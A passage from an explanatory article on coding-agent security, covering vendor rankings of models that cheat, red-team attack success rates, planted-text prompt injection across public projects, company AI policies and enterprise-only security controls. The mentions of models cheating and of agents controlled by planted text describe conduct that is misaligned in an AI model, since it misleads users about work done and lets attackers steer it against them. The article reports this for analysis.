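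A tool may also have more than one score. Cursor offers models from several companies as well as its own Composer, which started from Moonshot's Kimi. InternetUA lists Moonshot's models among the worst for cheating, but Cursor did so much further training that Composer could cheat more or less than Kimi.

Even a model with a low attack success rate can be vulnerable to repeated attempts. In Gray Swan's November competition, attacks succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 200 times against the most resistant model would have a 45% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker can make that many attempts with little effort by planting text in hundreds of public projects.

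### Companies adopt agents before they write rules

Surveys suggest that many companies don't use even the information they have. Checkmarx, which sells software for finding flaws in code, surveyed about 900 security professionals in 2024. It reported that AI was writing code at 99% of their organizations, but only 29% had any governance for generative AI. Another 15% had banned AI coding tools, so developers at many of those companies were apparently using them anyway.

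In a 2025 Checkmarx survey of more than 1,500 security managers and developers, only 18% said their organization had a policy on AI coding tools. The two surveys asked different questions, so this doesn't show that governance got worse. Checkmarx also benefits when companies worry about insecure code. But a company without a policy is unlikely to have compared vendors' approval prompts before buying.

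Some buyers have acted on security concerns. Samsung banned generative AI tools on company devices in 2023 after employees put sensitive code into ChatGPT, and Apple reportedly restricted ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot the same month. In March 2024, the US House of Representatives barred its staff from using Microsoft's Copilot, the office assistant, because it might send House data to unapproved cloud services. The House reversed course in September 2025, announcing a version with stronger data protections.

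All three were worried about confidential information leaving the organization, a risk buyers already understood from email and cloud storage. It is harder to find a company that publicly dropped a coding agent because planted text could control it. But companies rarely announce such decisions, and some may have rejected an agent during a trial and told only the vendor.

Large customers can also influence a product without leaving. Çelebi reports that corporate buyers provide 60% of Cursor's revenue, which gives them some power over its design. Similar influence may explain why Anthropic delayed making auto mode the default for its largest business customers.

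### Security as a paid extra

Vendors often respond to these customers by selling them security controls. According to Oninvest, individual Cursor plans cost $20 or $200 a month, while enterprise prices depend on features and company size. In late 2025, Cursor listed audit logs and detailed administrator controls only under its enterprise plan. Someone paying $200 a month got much more use of the models, but not those controls. GitHub likewise let only business customers choose files for Copilot to ignore.

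Much of this has an innocent explanation. A developer working alone has no employees to supervise and little use for an administrator's dashboard. The more basic protections are also widely available. Individual users of Claude Code, for example, get its sandbox and auto mode too.

A five-person company can hold thousands of customers' records and still be too small for an enterprise contract. If a security control costs the vendor almost nothing to provide, reserving it for enterprise plans makes the cheaper plan less safe mainly so that larger companies will pay more. The vendor then earns more from the buyers who care most about security, without necessarily having a reason to make the standard product safer.
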